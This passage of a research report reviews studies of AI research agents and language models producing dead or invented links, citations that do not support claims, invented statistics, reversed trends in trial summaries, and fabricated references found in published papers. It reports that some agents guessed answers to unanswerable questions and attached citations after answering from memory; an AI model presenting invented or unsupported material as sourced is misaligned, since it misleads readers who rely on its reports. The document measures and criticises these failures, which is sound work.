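| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% [3.8, 5.9] | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% [3.0, 7.7] | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% [4.7, 10.5] | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% [6.0, 11.4] | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% [6.2, 11.6] | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% [12.7, 13.9] | 5.2% |

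Pooled, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links and the eight search-augmented models 4.8%. Google's Gemini agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' pooled figure mostly reflects that one product and does not show that agents are worse in general. Google's agent did much worse than Google's search-augmented models, but OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its links, compared with about 7.7% for OpenAI's four search-augmented models together. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they had no access to its internals to confirm this.

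A search index always contains some pages that have since vanished, so a model that copies addresses from search results should produce a few stale links. Four OpenAI models produced no stale links. None of their roughly 109 broken links had an archived copy, which suggests that these models generated the addresses from memory even though they could search.

The ten systems in the table produced a total of 23,269 links, but the figure in the abstract is 53,090 links from ten models. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in DRBench, since it appears in the appendix as a total "across all models". Rao and colleagues excluded the other 13 systems for lack of usable data. Three of those had a hallucination rate of 100%, which the team took as a sign that they had not really retrieved anything. The range of 3% to 13% therefore covers only the ten systems that were kept.

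To compare fields, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA, which were written by experts in 32 fields. They checked 168,021 links, and 8.2% did not open. That failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude alone, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

These field results are weak evidence about fabrication because they count stale links together with hallucinated ones. More importantly, the software took the links from the lists that the search tools had returned, not from the text of the answers. A dead link on such a list mostly reflects an outdated search index. Medical sites often move or withdraw pages when guidelines change, and Rao and colleagues name this as a likely cause of the high medical rates.

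All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests described here covers the models released in autumn 2026. The table is therefore better evidence that citation problems remain when systems use search than of how large those problems are today.

### How firm the link figures are

Rao and colleagues concede in a footnote that genuine pages missing from the archive raise their rates of hallucinated links. They are therefore wrong to call these rates conservative lower bounds.

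The effect of gaps in the archive varies by system. For OpenAI's agent, 6.6% of links were dead but archived. If the archive holds copies of only 70% of the genuine pages that have died, the true share of genuine but dead links would be about 9.4%, and the share of likely inventions would fall from 3.5% to 0.7%. Under the same assumption, the share of likely inventions for Gemini's agent would fall from 13.3% to 11.1%, and the figures for the four OpenAI models with no dead but archived links would not change. The 70% is only an illustration, but it shows that the high rates are fairly secure and that the low ones could be much lower.

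The team argues that its figure is a lower bound mainly because it left out doubtful cases. To check these, the team reopened 600 ambiguous addresses from the ExpertQA test in a real browser. Of the addresses that had returned a 403, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so leaving them out was justified but excluded hardly any dead links. The DRBench analysis did count other failures as broken, including failed connections, and in the same audit about half of the addresses with such failures led to working sites.

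The software can also make the opposite error and count a made-up address as working, for instance because a website shows a general page for any address it doesn't recognise. Because errors occur in both directions, the rates are best read as estimates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter version of the method. It consults the archive only if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, classes ambiguous cases as unknown, and describes unarchived addresses as likely hallucinated.

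Even a low rate of hallucinated links can affect most long reports. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per report, so a 3.5% rate means about 1.4 hallucinated links per report. If each link fails independently, the chance that a report has none is 0.965^41, or about 23%, so about 77% of reports contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, because some topics are harder than others. If all the hallucinated links fell in 30% of the reports, those reports would average almost five each and the rest would have none. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per report, so its 13.3% rate means about 15 hallucinated links per report.

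Software can find most links that don't open a real page, and Rao and colleagues also tried letting models check their own links. There is no such simple test for a link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

### Whether the page supports the claim

Tests of support use two measures that give very different results. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the text they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a source that have citations supporting them. A report with ten well-sourced sentences and ten that need a source but have no citation would have 100% precision and 50% recall. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, on 50 English questions and found that its reports had 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall.

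In an early audit, Liu and colleagues (2023) checked whole sentences from four search engines that write answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Rao and colleagues report that users nonetheless rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

DRBench's FACT measure checks whether the content at a cited address supports the claim. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on this measure ranges from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. FACT rests on the assumption that the page can be retrieved. If the calculation leaves out dead links, the scores are too high. In that case, because 89.9% of the links from OpenAI's agent open, about 70% of its citations (78% of 89.9%) would lead to a working page that supports the claim.

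DRACO (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) draws its 100 tasks from questions people asked Perplexity's research product. Rao and colleagues note that the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its weakest areas. These scores come from marking schemes written for each task, so they can't be compared with FACT's percentages.

Averages of this kind can also make weak systems look better than they are, because a run that produces no report adds no bad citations. In tests of 14 models by Onweller and colleagues, the leading commercial models produced a cited report on 83% to 100% of tasks. Fewer than half of the openly available models produced any such reports, and those that did had success rates of 17% to 40%.

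A citation can support a claim that the model did not take from it, because a model may answer from memory and then attach a document that seems to match. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that models produced up to 57% of citations this way. The reader still gets a usable source if the document supports the claim, but the match is partly luck.

The most detailed comparison of commercial agents is DeepHalluBench, from *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* by Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026). They reconstructed each agent's work from what its web page displays, split the text into single claims, and compared every cited claim in the report with the documents it cited. If those documents did not support the claim, software searched everything else the agent had retrieved. If another document supported it, the claim counted as misattributed. If none did,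 it counted as fabricated, even if it was true.

The agents fabricated between 9.8% and 15.1% of their claims in this sense, and misattributed between 7.5% and 21.4%. Together, the two errors affected 22% or 23% of claims from the agents of Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, 28% from Grok's and 32% from an open-source agent by Salesforce. Even agents with similar totals differed in their mix of the two errors. OpenAI's agent fabricated more than most (14.6%) but misattributed the least (7.5%), while Salesforce's fabricated 10.6% and misattributed 21.4%.

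The test is better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how often they fail in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues selected 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. The checking software was right 95.2% and 87.3% of the time on two standard collections of claims, so its own errors could account for a noticeable part of a 22% rate.

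The 25 altered questions show how agents behave when the honest answer is that they found nothing. Google's agent gave no correct refusal in two attempts at each question. OpenAI's got 28% right and Salesforce's got 80%. But Salesforce's agent, like Qwen's, also failed all 25 difficult questions that did have an answer, so its refusals are little evidence of good judgement. This is what one would expect if agents differ in how readily they guess as well as in what they can find.

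### Which component introduces the error

Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in final reports back through the three open-source systems they studied (AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit). Their method starts with the component that wrote the final report and compares the unsupported sentence with the material that component received. If the material does not support the sentence, or if the component lost a citation, the search ends. Otherwise the method moves to the component that supplied the material and repeats the comparison, until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

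The method also sorts the errors by kind. A hallucination is a statement that the component's input does not support. The other kinds are citation errors, in which the component used material that had no source, gave no citation, or gave only some of the citations needed. GPT-5 mini made these judgements. When people classified 50 of AI-Q's sentences, they chose the same category as the model for 76% of them, so small differences between the figures mean little.

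| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The results cover 20 DRBench questions. The orchestrator, the component that assembles the final report, introduced most of the errors in AI-Q's reports, but it was not the least reliable component. In a separate sample, Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of those written by another component, the researcher. The orchestrator accounts for more of the reports' errors partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The tracing rule also contributes, because it searches backwards and stops at the first error. If the researcher invents a sentence and the orchestrator then removes its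 citation, the rule counts the error only against the orchestrator.

A system can have low recall and still invent few of its statements. MS-Agent's citations failed to support more than 70% of the sentences that needed a source, but only about a tenth of those failures were hallucinations. Usually the system had a basis for the statement but lost the link to it. If the traced errors are typical, roughly 8% of MS-Agent's sentences were hallucinated, compared with about 13% of AI-Q's, even though AI-Q has twice the recall. A reader can't tell a true statement with a lost source from an invented one without redoing the research.

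Summaries of a single document were the most reliable part of all three systems. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries contained a mistake, compared with 62.0% of sentences when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together. Merging sources thus seems riskier than shortening them, although the systems also use different models for these jobs.

Hirsch and colleagues tested their diagnosis by giving AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, which could be chance, given 50 questions and a standard error of about 4 points on each figure. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the notes were part of the problem.

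Zhan and colleagues divided each agent's work into three equal stages and traced later errors to the earlier ones they depended on. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage. All the agents they plotted also relied most on what they had found early, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. An early false claim therefore has more time to cause other errors, and the agent is less likely to use later evidence to correct it.

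TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, had the most serious failure. Its orchestrator repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Its citations supported only one in fourteen of the sentences that needed them, yet its reports scored close to MS-Agent's on RACE, DRBench's measure of report quality.

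## Tests of whether numbers and trends are reported correctly

A model can copy every number correctly from a real source and still report that something fell when it rose. This error is more likely when the source uses a layout or measure whose direction is easy to misread.

### How a rise becomes a fall

One cause of misreported trends is a mix-up of columns or years. Company accounts usually put the latest year first. Suppose a firm's table lists 340 complaints under 2025 and, to the right, 290 under 2024. Complaints rose by 50, but a model that reads the columns from left to right as earlier to later will report a fall from 340 to 290. Extracting the table from a PDF makes this error more likely, because the software may separate the headings from the numbers.

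A model can also swap the groups in a comparison. Suppose 12 of 100 patients on a new drug relapse, compared with 18 of 100 on a placebo, and the results table gives only the difference, −6 percentage points. The drug did better, but the minus sign shows this only if the reader knows that the table subtracts the placebo rate from the drug rate. A model that assumes the opposite order will report that the drug made relapses more common. Scales on which lower numbers are better cause similar confusion. A pain score that drops from 7 to 4 is an improvement, and 40th place is better than 60th.

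Confusing a quantity with its growth rate can make a slower rise look like a fall. If inflation falls from 8% one year to 4% the next, goods that cost 100 at the start cost 108 after one year and about 112 after two, so it would be wrong to report that prices fell. The same mistake is possible with any growth rate, such as that of debt or emissions.

The starting point of a comparison matters too. If a shop's sales were 100 in 2019, 60 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, sales in 2021 were a third higher than in 2020 but a fifth lower than in 2019. Writing that sales rose by a third "since 2019" combines a correct percentage with the wrong baseline and reports a fall as a rise.

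Finally, a summary can give a raw result and leave out the adjustment that reverses it. These death rates are invented:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 2 of 100 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |
| Hospital B | 27 of 900 (3%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |

Hospital A has the lower death rate for both kinds of patient, but its overall rate is more than twice as high as the other hospital's because it treats most of the severe cases. A study that adjusted for severity would find A safer, while a summary that gave only the overall rates would suggest the opposite even though every number was correct.

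The brain-imaging study by Fan and colleagues is a real example of a result that should be reported with its adjustment, although omitting the adjustment would not reverse the direction of the result. The study compared normal-weight people, with a body mass index (BMI) below 25, and obese people, with a BMI of 30 or more. It divided the brain into 246 regions, which gives 30,135 possible connections, and 10,041 of these, about a third, seemed to differ between the groups. Once the analysis included each person's exact BMI, the group label added almost no information, and the number of differences fell to 8. In a second, public dataset of 712 adults, it fell from 550 to 0.

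The adjusted result doesn't show that body weight is unrelated to brain connections, because the adjustment removes what defines the groups. Fan and colleagues call it a stress test, not a finding about obesity. A sound summary would give both counts and explain that the group difference largely reflects body mass index.

### How often models reverse a result

There is far less evidence on reversed trends than on false references. *GhostCite* alone covered 375,440 references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* analysis by Naddaf and Quill, suggests that AI may have put invalid references into tens of thousands of works published in 2025. The main measurement of reversed trends, which Fan and colleagues published in August 2026, covers 840 short reports about 30 clinical trials.

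The team drew on Evidence Inference 2.0, a public collection in which people read trial articles, marked the passage that answers a question, and recorded whether the treatment significantly increased or decreased an outcome. They sampled 200 records, each from a different article. The outcome increased in 112 and decreased in 88. They left out trials with no significant difference because those have no direction to reverse, so the test doesn't measure how often models report a null result as an effect.

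Two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each wrote two reports on every record with each of seven methods, for a total of 800 reports per method. For the audit of direction, a reviewer who did not know which method had produced each report read all the reports on 30 of the records, or 120 per method. The inversion rate in the last column excludes the unclear reports.

| Method | How it works | Direction kept | Reversed | Unclear | Inversion rate |
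|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | The model writes from the record | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Prompt-only | Instructions also warn against wrong numbers, directions and overstatement | 102 | 10 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Structured | The model fills in a fixed outline | 103 | 13 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Retrieval | The model must base its text on labelled blocks of evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Post-hoc verifier | A second pass corrects the draft against the record | 98 | 11 | 11 | 10.1% |
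| Hybrid template | The model picks the values and software puts them into set sentences | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | Software fixes the claims and the model writes the linking text | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0.0% |

Excluding the claim-locked method, 71 of the 681 reports that gave a clear direction (about 10%) had it backwards. Fan and colleagues write that every method received the same record for a given trial, and their records include the annotators' verdict on direction. If so, the models reversed results even though the correct direction was in their input.

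The six ordinary methods differ less than their inversion rates suggest. Each kept the right direction in 98 to 103 of its 120 reports. Retrieval has the lowest inversion rate but also the most unclear reports, so part of its advantage comes from stating a direction less often. The hybrid template was almost never unclear and was wrong most often, probably because its software prints a fluent sentence around whatever values the model picks. If the model puts two numbers in the wrong slots, the sentence clearly states the opposite result. A second pass over the draft left 11 inversions, compared with 14 for free-form writing.

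These comparisons are uncertain because each trial supplied four reports per method, so the template's 17 reversals could all come from five trials with confusing results. The labels look reliable, since a second reviewer agreed on 49 of 50 reports, although both reviewers belonged to the research team. The reviewers sorted reports only by whether the direction was right, so the audit doesn't show which of the mechanisms above caused the reversals.

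The 10% is also not a general rate for research summaries. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, the largest models reversed a relation in fewer than 1% of their outputs, but they only had to put a few simple facts into sentences. A trial result involves two groups, an outcome and often several numbers, so a model can get more things wrong. Summarizing many long documents could be even harder.

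The test also didn't include human writers, who misreport sources too. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks of published articles. In one, nearly 20% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals misreported the cited work. In the other, 25% of 250 citations in high-influence journals such as *Nature* and *Science* contained errors. These figures cover every kind of misquotation and don't include a separate human rate for reversed trends, so this evidence doesn't show whether models reverse results more often than people do.

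### Numbers with no source

Fan and colleagues also looked for invented numbers in the full set of trial reports. Software flagged any number that had no match in the record, and the researchers then inspected the flags for three of the methods. For free-form writing, 47 of the 213 flags were statistics that the record did not contain, equal to 5.9% of its 800 reports. For the hybrid template, 20 of the 89 flags were such statistics (2.5%). For the claim-locked method, none of the 181 flags were, and all were harmless mismatches or software errors.

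Judged by the raw flags alone, the claim-locked method would seem to have invented about twice as many numbers as the template. FActScore, the automatic score that was perfect for a reversed result in an earlier example, is misleading in the same way. The claim-locked reports had the lowest average FActScore of the seven methods, 0.55 compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for the others, although they were the only ones without a reversal. Large automated studies of numerical accuracy therefore need human checks for reversed results before anyone relies on their rankings.

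### Fixing the claim before the prose

Claim-locked reporting takes most decisions about content away from the language model. The invented study by Moreau and Lindt, in which graduate unemployment rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, shows how it would work:

1. Software called the claim builder turns the computed results into a list of permitted claims. One entry would hold the numbers 5.4 and 6.1, the direction "increase", the permitted strength of wording and a pointer to the original result. There would be no entry for "degrees have lost their value", because no result supports it.
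2. A risk auditor compares each entry with a list of known problems in that field, such as a missing adjustment.
3. A policy controller lowers the permitted strength of any claim with a problem, or blocks the claim altogether. It can never raise the strength.
4. A renderer, which is ordinary software and not a language model, prints the numbers and the direction from the list.
5. The language model writes the sentences that link these statements, under instructions about what it may not claim.

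A single entry for the brain-imaging study contains both counts, 10,041 and 8. The renderer has to print both, so the model can't report only the larger one. The entry also allows only "cautious" wording and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect".

The audit found no inversions largely because of this design. The software copied the annotators' direction into the list and printed it, and the reviewer compared the report with that same direction. The audit therefore shows that the model's linking text did not contradict the printed claim, but not that the system can work out the direction of a result from an article.

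The researchers also tested whether repeated runs on the same results would produce the same numbers, measuring the overlap between reports. If one report contains 5.4, 6.1 and 0.7 and another contains 5.4, 6.1 and 13, they share two of four different numbers, an overlap of 50%. In the brain-imaging task, the overlap was 32.3% for free-form writing, 61.1% for the hybrid template and 98.5% for claim-locked reporting. Someone who asks for a free-form report twice may therefore see a largely different selection of numbers from the same data. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a high overlap shows only that the content is stable, since a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

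The list of claims alone raised the overlap to 85.0%, and adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%. The auditor and controller barely changed the overlap, but they cut the number of strongly worded, unhedged sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report. Four reviewers who did not know which method had produced each report also found the fewest overstatements in the claim-locked reports.

Claim-locked reports are faster to produce than reports made with the other methods the team timed, because the model has less to read and write. With DeepSeek as the writer, a claim-locked brain-imaging report took about 77 seconds, compared with 112 for a free-form report and 295 for one with a second checking pass. The second pass also used more than three times as much combined input and output text as the claim-locked method.

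Setting up the system takes more work, because someone has to compute the results, store them in a structured form, and define the types of claim and the known risks for each field. The system passes on any error in that material. Claim locking therefore suits a hospital or statistics office that reports its own data. A deep research agent starts from web pages and PDFs, so a model would first have to extract the direction of a result from a paragraph or table. If the model misread the source, the system would lock in the wrong direction and repeat it consistently.

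### Checks on single numbers

A more modest approach checks each number when it is displayed. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), has the model tag each number with a link to an entry in a trusted database. Software compares the number with the entry and shows a "verified" mark only if they match under a stated rule. The rule may require an exact match, allow rounding, or accept a near miss if the text includes a word such as "about". A number with no tag never gets the mark, even if it is correct.

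Solatorio proves that the software can't mark a number that fails the rule, and that a model can't fake the mark by writing a tick in its text. The proofs don't cover how often models will tag their numbers, and Solatorio warns that poor tagging would leave many correct numbers unmarked. Whether a misleading number gets the mark also depends on the rule. Solatorio's example of a misleading answer is 6% for Philippine economic growth in 2024, when the official figure is 5.7%. A tagged 6% would get the mark under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers.

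More importantly for trends, the check covers only the values, not the words around them. "Graduate unemployment fell from 6.1% to 5.4%" could carry two verified marks even if the rate had risen from 5.4% to 6.1%, since both numbers are in the database. Solatorio expects some users to take the marks as a guarantee of the whole statement. If they do, the marks could make a reversed trend more convincing.

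Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) check whole findings in *Nomad*, a system that searches a collection of documents for findings that nobody has asked about. An explorer proposes a finding, and a separate verifier checks it against the same sources and returns it for more work if the support is weak. They report that the sources strongly supported the figures in Nomad's reports on United Nations documents, World Health Organization documents, and research papers about AI agents.

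Nomad writes its full report only after a finding has passed the verifier. This keeps out poorly supported findings, but the verifier can't catch a trend that gets reversed when the system expands a short finding into a long report. Jia and colleagues also score the finished report and show the scores to the reader. To catch reversed trends, this scoring would have to compare the direction of each trend as well as check for matching numbers.

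### Survey tables

The survey company Researchscape reviews documents that its clients use AI to generate from its data. In one week it reviewed three, and all contained significant mistakes about the surveys. One broke the results down by a demographic question that was not in the questionnaire. Another treated a different company's question as part of the study.

Researchscape also found figures for subgroups presented as figures for everyone, and vice versa. This error can easily reverse a trend. Suppose 40% of all respondents used a product last year and 35% do this year, while the figure for people under 30 this year is 50%. A summary that uses the 50% as this year's overall figure would show a 10-point rise instead of a 5-point fall.

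Models also made mistakes on questions that allow several answers, because they added the answers together. In the company's example, 30% of respondents used only product Y, 6% used only Z and 4% used both, so 40% used at least one of them. Adding the totals for Y (34%) and Z (10%) counts the people who used both twice and gives 44%. The company's post gives the wrong total as 50%, which doesn't match this calculation.

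Three documents from one company are too few to establish an error rate. Researchscape also has a commercial interest, since it checks human-written documents as part of its standard service but charges extra to check AI-generated ones. It acknowledges that people make some of the same mistakes, but reports that human-written documents take much less time to check.

### Two published figures

A report on AI in African farming, by Accenture's African business and researchers at IE University in Madrid, reverses the order of two countries in an index of how ready governments are to use AI. The report ranks Ghana 47th and Uganda 74th in the index's 2023 edition, according to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS. The article gives the true ranks as 141st for Ghana and 132nd for Uganda, which puts Ghana nine places behind Uganda rather than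 27 ahead.

The original table confirms that both of the report's ranks are wrong. In Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023), Türkiye is 47th and Brunei 74th, and neither Ghana nor Uganda is among the first 99 countries. An editor who knew the region might have questioned Ghana's rank of 47th without looking it up, because no African country ranked above 61st, as Barlaman Today's *Morocco closes in on African top five for Government AI Readiness Index* (2023) reported when the index came out. The number doesn't come from the 2025 edition either, which put Ghana 85th, according to Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index*.

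Accenture denies that AI caused the report's errors and attributes them to people. GPTZero, the detection company that found the errors, says its analysis doesn't prove AI wrote the text, Dagens PS reports. The published report reversed the ranks, but it isn't confirmed that a language model made the error.

The second figure comes from a KPMG report on customer experience and AI agents, which KPMG has since withdrawn. The report cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* points out that the figure was 71% in KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month.

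Two accounts of that survey support the higher number. Dataconomy's *KPMG CEOs prioritize AI investment in 2025* (2025) reports 71% of 1,350 chief executives, up from 64% a year earlier. People Matters' *India's CEOs bet big on AI* also gives 71% worldwide, and 65% for India. A reader who compared the 55% with the previous year's 64% would conclude that interest in AI had fallen 9 percentage points, when the survey found that it had risen 7.

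The 55% could still be a genuine figure from another KPMG survey or from a subgroup, since a single country can differ widely from the total, as India does at 65%. The credit "KPMG research" is too vague for a reader to check. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* notes that the same report's user numbers for Doctolib, an online service for booking medical appointments, also seem to be from the wrong year. They appear to date from 2022, but the report dates their source to 2025, which GPTZero also marks as wrong.

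## Audits of references in published papers

A consultancy decides for itself when a report is ready, whereas a scientific paper normally has to satisfy its authors, an editor and two or more outside reviewers before it is published. When a published paper contains a fabricated reference, each of these people either missed it or didn't check the references.

Several teams have searched published papers for such references. The two largest audits report very different totals, about 4,000 and about 147,000, largely because they count different things.

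### References missing from every database

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. It covers the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that it included 2,471,758 papers with 125,615,773 references. The team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier.

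CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software looked up the record for each identifier and compared it with the details printed in the reference. After filters removed likely false alarms from the mismatches, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining works. The team recorded a reference error if the work existed under another identifier, and called the reference fabricated if none of the four databases had it.

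One audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. Roughly one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one paper in 458, and for papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

For those same seven weeks the team also reports a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers. One paper in 277 is only 36.1 per 10,000, but both figures are right. The 56.9 counts fabricated references and the 36.1 counts papers that contain any, and dividing one by the other gives about 1.6 fabricated references per affected paper. The unit also changes the size of the rise. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers grew about 14-fold from its 2023 level of roughly 4, while the share of affected papers grew about tenfold. (The 12-fold rise in many news reports stops at the end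 of 2025, when the rate was 51.3.)

Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. These figures probably count affected papers, since they fit the audit's overall average of 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. They would fit the average for references, 16.4, only if nearly all the papers were reviews. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which give them more chances to include a bad reference, so the gap doesn't show that their authors are more careless. The gap still matters because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews.

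Most of the affected papers (2,564) had one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references the team checked in a 2025 article on urinary diversion surgery were fabricated. The fabricated references all suited the article's narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. Other articles have cited some of these non-existent works, and some appear in systematic reviews, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

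The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. The team didn't estimate how many fabricated references the audit missed, and there are probably many. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so the audit could find a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier. In the neurocritical care test by Seifi and Seyfi, more than half of the fabricated references had neither a PubMed number nor a DOI. This method would have skipped them unless someone had added an identifier later.

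Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports other reservations from outside experts. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, objected that the team didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones.

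### An estimate from the growth in untraceable titles

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measure the share of references whose titles nobody can find, and how much that share has grown since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They don't label any single reference as fabricated.

The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of these hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). The fourth is PubMed Central, from which they took a random 10% of recent papers. Software looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles the software had misread, which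 left 1.54% without a match. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a title if the work was there or if at least three records mentioned it.

Many of the titles still unmatched belong to real works that the databases lack. Such works already left a fairly steady share of titles unmatched before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues treat that share as background and count only the increase. If 0.3% of titles had no match in November 2022 and 0.7% had none in August 2025 (invented figures), the estimate would be 0.4%. They use a regression to make this comparison for every month, holding constant which journals and conferences the papers cite. They then multiply each month's increase by that month's number of references to get the number of additional unmatched references.

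| Archive | References collected | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central's count must refer to the whole archive, because 0.27% of the sample's roughly 280,000 monthly references is only about 760. SSRN's high rate seems to be based on little data, since a count of 767 at 1.91% implies about 40,000 usable references that month, a tenth of SSRN's monthly average.

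The data end in August 2025, so part of the year's total of 146,932 is a forecast. Zhao, Wang and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts and used it to project the remaining months. Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* also describes a manual check. Eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. In all four archives, the share of these references that did not exist agreed with the statistical estimate, within the margin of error for a sample of 100.

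### Why one total is 36 times the other

| | *Lancet* audit | Four-archive study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million, all from PubMed Central | 2.5 million, of which 0.37 million from PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025, projected to December |
| References | Only those with a PubMed identifier | Only those with a title |
| What counts | A reference that fails every search | The rise in untraceable titles since November 2022 |
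| Total | 4,046 in about three years | 146,932 in 2025 |

The choice of archives explains only a small part of the gap. Both studies include PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two thirds of the August 2025 count by Zhao and colleagues. Its papers have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means around 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The two results differ by a factor of about 27 for much the same archive.

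Most of that difference must come from the studies' definitions and methods. The *Lancet* team dropped every reference without an identifier and then filtered out doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues kept both kinds of reference, and their count also includes some that this report would call garbled. They would count the constructed example's garbled title, "Early Careers after College", because it differs too much from the real title to match under their rules, even though the article exists.

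The 4,046 cases are therefore best treated as a minimum, and anyone with the list could look them up. The larger figure is probably closer to the number of untraceable references in print, but it depends on the assumption that nothing except language models raised the unmatched share after 2022.

### Smaller samples checked by hand

Naddaf and Quill report an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks to publishers. It covered just over 4,000 works that five large publishers released in 2025. Grounded AI's software ranked the works by the number of serious faults in their references and by how closely those faults resembled the ones in 20,000 papers that language models had written for the purpose. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious works. In 65, at least one reference seemed to match no real publication. In another 22, the suspicious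 references were genuine, and the remaining 13 cases were unclear.

Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6%. *Nature* applied that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly works of 2025 to estimate that more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86,000 to 141,000. The true number could be even higher, because nobody checked the few hundred other works with some risk and because smaller publishers have less money for screening. The 1.6% rate is also about seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate of one paper in 458 for the same year. This again suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed many invalid references, although the two samples cover different subjects.

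Several audits have examined papers from computer science conferences. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They flagged references in at least 53 of them, or 1.1%, according to Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. GPTZero sells the software it used, and its own staff confirmed the results.

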